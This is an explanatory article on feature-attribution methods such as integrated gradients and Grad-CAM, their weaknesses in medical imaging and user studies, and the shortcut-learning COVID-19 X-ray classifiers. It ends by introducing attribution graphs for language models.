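Both integrated-gradients results are correct. With the (0, 0) baseline, the scores split the credit for changing both inputs. With the (1, 0) baseline, they credit $x_2$ for the change it makes when $x_1$ is already present. The model and output are the same in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret the scores. The score of 0 for $x_1$ is especially easy to misread, because setting $x_1$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

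The path from baseline to input is also a choice. If we start at (0, 0) and raise $x_1$ fully before changing $x_2$, the scores are 0 and 1, and the reverse order gives 1 and 0. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a different path, and notes that completeness holds on any path. The 2017 paper argued that the straight line was uniquely justified. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that researchers have since found counterexamples to that claim. They also prove that other sets of conditions do single out integrated gradients, though a user would have to accept those conditions first.

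With the usual black baseline, a black pixel on an X-ray gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it, because the pixel matches the baseline and $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Healthy lungs look dark because they are full of air, so their scores will tend to be low regardless of how much the model relies on them.

### COVID-19 classifiers and their mismatched training data

In 2020, many researchers published classifiers that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what evidence such models use. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study the following year (Allen School, 2021). The original teams had mostly released instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves, so the three researchers built and audited hundreds of versions,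 according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their findings are therefore about close copies of the published classifiers.

They assembled two training sets from public collections:

| Training set | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the published studies | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from figures in scientific papers and from websites |
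| Better-matched alternative | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

In both sets, the positive X-rays come from one collection and the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicts the label in training, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

The models did almost perfectly on new X-rays from their own sources, but much worse on X-rays from the other training set's sources. DeGrave and colleagues measured how well the models scored COVID-19 X-rays above negative ones, using AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 with one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 with the other, so the models lost between 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. An operator who tested only on the original sources would not have seen this drop.

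A drop in accuracy can have several causes, so DeGrave and colleagues tested explanations other than reliance on the wrong evidence. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning irrelevant details, also lost accuracy. The two sets might also have defined COVID-19 differently, since images chosen for publication probably show obvious disease, while a patient with a positive laboratory test may have clear lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

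The maps use expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines instead of one. The baselines were the COVID-negative training images, so each map shows how an X-ray's score differs from the scores of typical negatives. Recomputing some of the maps with baselines from the other dataset gave similar results.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, so an operator who looked at only a few might have been reassured. In others, the strongest scores were on the letters marking the patient's left or right side, or on arrows and other annotations. For one COVID-positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners, and for another, only the diaphragm was highlighted.

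Recognising these highlighted features as evidence of shortcuts took outside knowledge. The arrows are an obvious shortcut only to someone who knows that the positive images came partly from scientific figures, where arrows are common. The diaphragm and the outline of the heart are real anatomy, and a software engineer might well accept them as sensible evidence. But radiologists don't routinely examine them for COVID-19, and they know that both can look different depending on how the patient stood and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. In the Spanish data, the beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the images in the COVID-19 collection and 4.7% of those in the other collection. A model could therefore classify many of these images correctly by recognising the direction of the beam.

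### Editing the X-rays to check the maps

The maps suggested which features mattered, and DeGrave and colleagues then changed those features to see whether the output moved. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. In a separate test they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive collection. As a control, they made 1,000 random edits of the same size for each test. The paper gives the results in log odds, which convert to these probabilities:

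| Edit | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before | After | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray's shoulders move to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

The marker's effect on the negative X-ray is startling because the lungs in it are unchanged. The other two edits had far larger effects than random edits but would not have changed the diagnosis at any ordinary threshold, so the model must also have been using other features. These results are for individual images, so they show that the marker and the shoulders can change the output, but not how much of the models' overall accuracy depends on them.

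The team also looked for shortcuts that nobody had thought of by training generative adversarial networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and back. In this method, one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. These changes alone would have shown only how the collections differ, so the team fed the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. The classifiers were therefore responding to at least one of the changes, but the test can't show which had the most effect because they were all made together.

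Testing at another hospital would not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it and still do well on the other hospital's images. The team inferred that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance, based on the accuracy the models lost on outside data and the shortcuts that still worked there. This is plausible, but they did not measure that share directly.

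### Seven methods against radiologists' outlines

In the COVID-19 study, the maps were useful because they highlighted things that turned out to matter. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 test of how often maps highlight the part of an X-ray that a radiologist would point to. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the test, which covered seven widely used methods, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which is probably the most common method in medical imaging.

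Grad-CAM works near the end of the network rather than at the pixels. By then, a typical image classifier has reduced the picture to a coarse grid, with many numbers in each cell for the patterns the network found there. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how much each pattern matters for the chosen class, weights the patterns by those estimates, adds them up, and stretches the resulting grid over the image. This usually produces a smooth blob, which is easy to look at but can't outline a thin or intricate shape.

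Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays to serve as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely one expert is likely to match another. The team compared the heat maps and the second group's outlines with the reference using two measures. Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match. The hit rate measures only how often the highest-scoring point falls inside the reference outline.

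All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists, and Grad-CAM was generally the best of them. Its results varied a lot by finding:

| Finding | Grad-CAM's overlap compared with the radiologists' | Grad-CAM's hit rate compared with the radiologists' |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten | 24% lower | 29% lower |
| Lung lesion | 76% lower | 66% lower |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 128% higher | Not significantly higher |

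Small findings and findings with complicated shapes were the hardest, as one would expect from the coarse grid. The consolidation result is probably due more to radiologists disagreeing considerably about where consolidation begins and ends than to Grad-CAM's accuracy. Overlap can't exceed 1, so for the maps to be 128% better, the second group's overlap with the reference must have been below 0.44.

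Maps also tended to match the reference better when the model was more confident, but the correlation across all findings was only 0.285, so high confidence is a poor substitute for checking the map. The COVID-19 classifiers could be very confident about an X-ray with the wrong marker on it.

A mismatch between an attribution map and the reference may mean that the map failed or that the model used other evidence. The classifier detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was 0.163 and its highest point landed on the device only 35.5% of the time. The model may have recognised the devices while Grad-CAM was too coarse to trace a thin tube, or it may have relied on other signs that a patient was seriously ill, which the map located correctly. The operator needs a better map in the first case and a better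 model in the second, but the overlap score doesn't show which is needed. The Saporta team acknowledged that it could not separate the two explanations.

An attribution map that matches a radiologist's expectations is also ambiguous evidence. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained models to look for particular shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray collections. It found that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used collection compiled by computer scientists, but found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image, including the lungs, so a model that used them could produce a map centred on the lungs, which a radiologist would approve.

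### What complete and linear methods cannot settle

DeGrave and colleagues chose a method from the integrated-gradients family partly for its mathematical guarantees, which they took to mean that important pixels get credit and unimportant ones do not. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) showed that such guarantees are weaker than they sound. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

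Suppose an operator wants to know whether a classifier's output responds to small changes in a watermark on an X-ray, and has only the attribution to go on. Call the chance of correctly answering "it responds" the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly answering "it doesn't" the specificity, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the description. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

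Someone who ignores the map and randomly answers "it responds" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is exactly at this limit. So no rule for reading the map can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around its current value and the baseline reaches beyond the small range the operator is asking about, as a black image nearly always does. The second is that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones that behave one way near the X-ray and follow straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this second assumption. Most attribution methods do work for a model known to be linear, because it doesn't meet the assumption.

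Three invented models with a single input show why the result holds. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Flat near 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Falling near 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 0.80 for all three models. Yet raising the input slightly would raise one model's output, leave another's unchanged and lower the third's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that models like these exist for any pair of behaviours the operator might want to distinguish, and linearity extends the argument to many inputs. The plain gradient at 1 is positive for the first model, zero for the second and negative for the third.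 Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is reliable for this kind of question if the change in input is small enough. It can't be used to determine what would happen if someone removed the watermark altogether.

People do make the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted near-zero SHAP values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the zero for $x_1$ in the multiplication example.

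The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might still be informative in practice, even without a guarantee, if training rarely produces the awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 examples per network, they varied one input at a time and recorded whether the output rose, fell or stayed about the same. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting these changes. Gradients and other simple local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as badly as guessing.

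The image result is limited evidence against attribution maps, because each test varied a single pixel. One pixel rarely matters to an image classifier, and operators usually ask about a whole marker or lung. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but this experiment doesn't show how well maps work for groups in real X-ray models. DeGrave and colleagues' maps did lead them to a marker that mattered to the classifier.

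Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating a concrete question and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether a watermark affects a prediction, the operator can vary the watermark many times and record the outputs. The marker swap is a test of this kind. Such a test can answer only the question the operator thought to ask. Editing an X-ray may also make it unnatural in ways that shift the output by themselves, which is why the 1,000 random edits were needed. A map can still help the operator decide what to edit. Researchers can also check a map by planting a known shortcut, because they then know the right answer in advance.

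*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" has a different sense here, that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose side markers and shoulder position predict the label equally well. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on the markers, and another a model that relies mostly on the shoulders, with the same accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't be stable. An operator who sees the map change after routine retraining therefore can't assume that the new model is worse.

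### Heat maps in medical imaging since 2025

Several recent papers report much closer agreement between Grad-CAM and experts than the Saporta study did. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) found an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 lung scans, and the highest-scoring point fell in the right place 91% of the time. The few tumours the maps missed were mostly tiny or faint. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a 2026 review, gives overlaps of 0.71 for heart MRI and 0.68 for heart ultrasound. The organs, scan types and target sizes all differ from those in the Saporta study, so these figures don't show that Grad-CAM has improved since then. A coarse heatmap can cover a large structure in a predictable place much more easily than a small lesion.

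The lung cancer paper also tested whether maps help doctors. Three radiologists read the scans first without the maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the scans, because the second reading always had the maps. Showing the maps in the first reading for half the scans would have made the comparison fairer. The result also provides little evidence about whether maps help when a model relies on shortcuts, since a doctor would then need the map to raise doubts rather than to confirm a tumour.

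Some studies still use informal checks for shortcuts. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from correct predictions. They judged that 93 focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but 9 highlighted image artefacts, so at least two maps did both. A focus on the chest therefore did not rule out attention to an artefact. Only an edit like the marker swap could show whether the artefacts in those nine images changed the prediction.

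Some systems now turn the maps into text. *IHRAS* (2025), which writes chest X-ray reports, uses a second model to name the anatomical region that Grad-CAM highlights, and passes that name to the language model that writes the report. Named structures are easier for a doctor to read than a coloured overlay. But "left lung" in a report sounds like a finding, and a reader who sees only the text can't tell whether the highlighted area was a coarse blob that also covered a marker.

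Other researchers look for shortcuts before training begins. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduces AutoQC, which checks large X-ray collections for potential problems and suggests images for human review. Its premise is that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to one kind of network, and that adding more data does not necessarily remove them. This fits the findings of DeGrave and colleagues, since the clues to most of the shortcuts they found lay in where the images came from. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't inspect the training data, but it can swap markers on its own X-rays and see whether the output changes.

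## Experiments that plant a fault and ask people to find it

DeGrave and colleagues had to work out which shortcuts their X-ray classifiers used, so they had no known answer to check the maps against. Other researchers plant a fault in a model so that they can check whether a map reveals it and whether the people reading the map notice.

Suppose a classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and an operator looks at an attribution map and approves the model anyway. The map may be wrong and fail to highlight the tag. It may be right but ambiguous, for example because maps of sound models also highlight the tag. Or the map may be clear, but the operator doesn't know that the tag has nothing to do with disease. A better mapping method would fix only a wrong map. An ambiguous map calls for a follow-up test, and an operator who lacks knowledge needs training.

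### Replacing learned weights with random ones

An attribution map has a basic fault if it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a photograph, replaced the weights in the layer nearest the network's output with random numbers, and computed the map again. They continued back through the layers until nothing the network had learned was left. Such a network gives meaningless answers, so if its map looks the same as before, the map can't have been explaining the original answers.

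They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A large network can memorise these well enough to match more than 95% of them on its training images, but it can only guess on new images. A map that explains how images relate to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the real labels.

The weight test gave these results:

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map | Result |
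|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, but the signs of the scores change | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the results looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in an image without a trained model.

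A small example shows why the result was mixed. Suppose an image's four pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trained model's gradients are 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. Gradient times input gives 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.3. With random gradients of −0.4, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7, it gives 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.7. The two bright pixels stand out both times because the dark ones always score zero. In the real experiment, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, even though the signed pixel rankings were by then unrelated to the original ones. If software colours pixels by the size of the score and ignores its sign, an operator could easily accept a map of a network that has lost most of what it learned.

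### Is the randomisation test sound?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the images used. When an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit. If so, its map will resemble the trained network's because both maps are correct, and the resemblance is not evidence against the mapping method.

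Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A good map of the trained network should highlight only the espresso, while a map of an untrained network would not be expected to favor it. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to show which of the existing methods are better.

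Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the scoring. The test often measures the similarity of two maps with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares them patch by patch. Part of its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the scores vary within the patch on each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much the two sets of scores vary together, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method returned new random noise each time, $\sigma_{AB}$ would average zero and the similarity would be close to zero, which is the best possible result. Plain gradients produce noisy maps, so noise may explain some of their success.

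Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still extract the same features. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can, so the map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. This argument gets weaker as the randomisation moves down the network, and the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

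A different test favoured guided backpropagation, however. Binder and colleagues covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and checked whether the model's output changed most where the map had its highest scores. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues also report earlier work in which integrated gradients passed the randomisation test once the comparison took account of the scores' signs.

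Researchers still use the test, but they now draw weaker conclusions from it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be no use for a particular task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test alongside other measures. It found that one method, SplitLRP, gave nearly identical maps after the last three layers of the network were randomised, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other ways of studying a network's internals. It proposes that researchers run the same analysis on randomised networks and check that their finding is stronger in the trained one. When it applied this check to probing, which trains a small classifier to read information from a network's internal values, some findings disappeared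 and others shrank substantially.

If people using an attribution map fail to find a planted fault, an operator could treat that as a reason to distrust the mapping method on that task, but finding the fault is only weak evidence that the method works.

### Judging dog classifiers by their maps

A map that does depend on the model may still not help the person reading it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested both maps and readers. They planted faults in the training data, the model's weights, and the images given to the finished model.

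To plant one fault in the training data, the researchers placed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo. With the animals removed, the model still told the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. The attribution maps revealed this well, matching the pattern the researchers expected with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

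Maps were much less useful for other faults. When the team gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, a mislabelled image's map looked much the same as the map from a model trained with the right label. In another test, they gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps looked fairly similar to those of a model trained on clothing, with a similarity of 0.7, so an operator comparing them by eye would miss a difference that a simple calculation reveals: the two rankings of the pixels had almost no correlation.

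The team then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs with each model's breed predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

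Participants firmly rejected models with a random last layer or shuffled training labels, and models given breeds they had never seen. Their main reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could tell without a map. A model that relied on the background gave them less help, because the team tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training. The average ratings were:

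| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on the background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. People who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher.

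For every method, most participants said that the faulty model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some of them recommended the model despite this warning sign. This may be because they had no way to tell whether the odd map accurately showed a fault in the model or came from a bad mapping method.

Everyone in the study saw maps, so the ratings can't show how much the maps added to the predicted labels. The team did not measure how long people took. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may rely on labels less when they know nothing about the subject. Most people can recognise a mislabelled Chihuahua, but few could spot a wrong bone age on an X-ray.

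### Shortcuts the investigator does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied investigators who do not know what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding an artefact to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classed a model as faulty if adding the artefact to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the artefact's class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

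For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the average similarities between maps were:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged images, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model with sound model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

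The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71). An operator who suspects the tag and sees it highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound model is faulty. The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues is a much better test, because it measures whether the output changes.

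On untagged images, guided backpropagation produced highly similar maps for the two models, so the fault left little trace. The other three methods had similarity scores below 0.4, which the paper's scale treats as weak, so the fault did change their maps. But an operator usually has only the faulty model and can't know that its maps should look different. A map of an untagged image also can't highlight a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure detection and concludes, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts.

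Confirming a suspected fault with an attribution map is easier than discovering one. Someone who suspects the tag can choose images that have it, compute the map for the class it goes with, and look at the corner. Someone with no suspicion has to come across the tag by chance. If 2% of the images have a tag, a random sample of 20 will contain no tagged images about two times in three, since $0.98^{20}$ is about 0.67. Even if the sample does include a tagged image, that person has to pick out the bright corner from the other bright patches and know that the tag is medically irrelevant. A blurred background is even harder to find because it has no distinct shape, and the methods struggled to reveal it even when the team knew it was there.

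The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The median ratings for the faulty models were:

| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
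|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

In the uninformed group, the maps had a statistically significant benefit, lowering the median from 4 to 3. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a model they should have rejected. In the informed group, the same drop was not statistically significant.

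Only the informed participants who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. These scores come from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes. A tester who knows about a possible shortcut can use TCAV to test for it directly. Participants who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a median rating of 3, so they did not distinguish it from the faulty one. The team reported ratings but no times.

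### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

In the 2020 paper *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than \$50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input feature, so its plots show exactly how it works. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model.

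The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise:

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The 1994 data may not fit the present day | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified examples are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| The average age stands in for missing ages | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contain the same information | 3 of 11 |
| The groupings of weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
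| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

Any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as finding a problem. Even with this generous marking, participants found only 2.5 problems each on average, though they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

To create the missing-age problem, the team replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. This put a sharp spike at 38 in the plot. One participant remarked on the spike, then said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot was right and the spike was hard to miss, but the participant also needed the habit of asking why 38-year-olds would earn so much more than people of 37 or 39, and the knowledge that analysts often fill gaps with an average.

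Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw doctored charts that showed the least important features as the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable as the other participants did. When asked what the score axis meant, only 5.6% described it accurately for charts of single predictions, and 1.9% for each of the other two types of chart. Around half did not understand the charts at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels. About two-thirds still rated the model above neutral for deployment.

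Participants' confidence was partly justified, because those who felt they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. More experienced participants read the charts better, were less willing to deploy the model, and were slightly more sceptical of the explanations, with a correlation of −0.17 for scepticism. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. No group worked without a tool. The survey took 44 minutes on average, but the team did not measure how long anyone took to find a fault.

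Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026, *From Curiosity to Caution*) observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists using tools of this kind. They found that curiosity drove the novices, while the experts cared more about efficiency and caution. This fits the survey, in which experienced people were more sceptical.

### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more readily when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced. The formula added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

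Participants who saw a formula with only two features were better at predicting its output. But in three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the overpricing less than people who did not see it. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was fairly small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.35 in the second and fourth. In the first two experiments, people who had no model gave the best estimates for another apartment with an unusual layout, whose sale price was known.

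The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

The extra numbers probably caused this result by distracting people from the apartment itself, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. The cause was not a wrong or ambiguous explanation, because the formula was exact, or a lack of knowledge, because most people know that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment. To avoid the same distraction, an operator might do well to form a view of the input before opening the map. That advice is still a guess for expert users and neural networks, because the experiments tested neither.

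### Time and accuracy in studies from 2025

Operators would most like to know whether explanations help them find faults faster. The radiologists who read lung scans faster with maps were diagnosing patients, not debugging a model. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) measured time on a debugging task, in which people judged a classifier's predictions using similar training examples as explanations. People took 12.9 seconds per item when a new method chose the examples, about 18% less than the 15.7 seconds with a standard method. The sample was probably about 95 people, judging by the test statistics. Both groups had explanations, so the result doesn't show that either method is faster than having none. People rated the examples less helpful when the model was wrong (around 3.2) than when it was right (around 4.4).

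*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) measured accuracy while varying the order in which people saw correct and incorrect explanations. The first experiment appears from its statistics to have had roughly 40 participants. Accuracy was about 76% whatever the order. It was 80% on correct items and 69% on incorrect ones, so people missed about three in ten errors. The comparison had no group without explanations.

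Many evaluations of debugging tools are much smaller. *HiBug2* (2025), a tool for finding groups of images on which a classifier fails, had four practitioners compare it with its predecessor. All four preferred the new tool, but the comparison did not measure speed or accuracy. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) ran six sessions in which graduate students marked the concepts they thought a model should not use. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, write that there is little to no empirical evidence of how effective such tools are in practice. They have so far interviewed four academic researchers, some of whom relied more on print statements and logs than on specialised tools.

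One study, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), did find a clear benefit. It asked people to work out which event triggered an agent's faulty behaviour. Some used ASQ-IT, which lets users request clips of situations they describe, and others watched videos chosen by a program called HIGHLIGHTS. The ASQ-IT users identified the trigger more accurately. Six of them changed their minds along the way, and four of those six improved their scores. For six of eight participants, the right answer was obvious as soon as they asked for the relevant clip. Like the concept scores that helped informed testers reject a faulty dog classifier, ASQ-IT lets people test a particular suspicion. However, the groups were small, and the study compared ASQ-IT with another kind of explanation.

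## Attribution graphs for language models and the hours they take to read

The maps in those experiments scored pixels or table columns. For a language model, an attribution map scores the tokens of the prompt, so it can't show the steps between reading the prompt and answering. For example, a good model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A map would probably highlight "Dallas", "capital" and "state". It could look the same whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had simply memorised that "Dallas" and "Austin" go together, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt and can't get a score. The difference matters to an operator because a memorised link doesn't help the model with a town that rarely appeared in the training text.

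Written reasoning adds to the reading time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and the highest scores in a map of the answer may well fall on the last few lines of that reasoning. The operator then needs another map for each token in those lines.

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method intended to show the intermediate steps in a language model's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal parts of a model affected which others as it produced one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

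### Building a graph

Most layers of a language model have an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part made of neurons, which processes the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce their output from a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on the average token. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages that activate it, and calls it a "Texas" feature if they all mention Texas.

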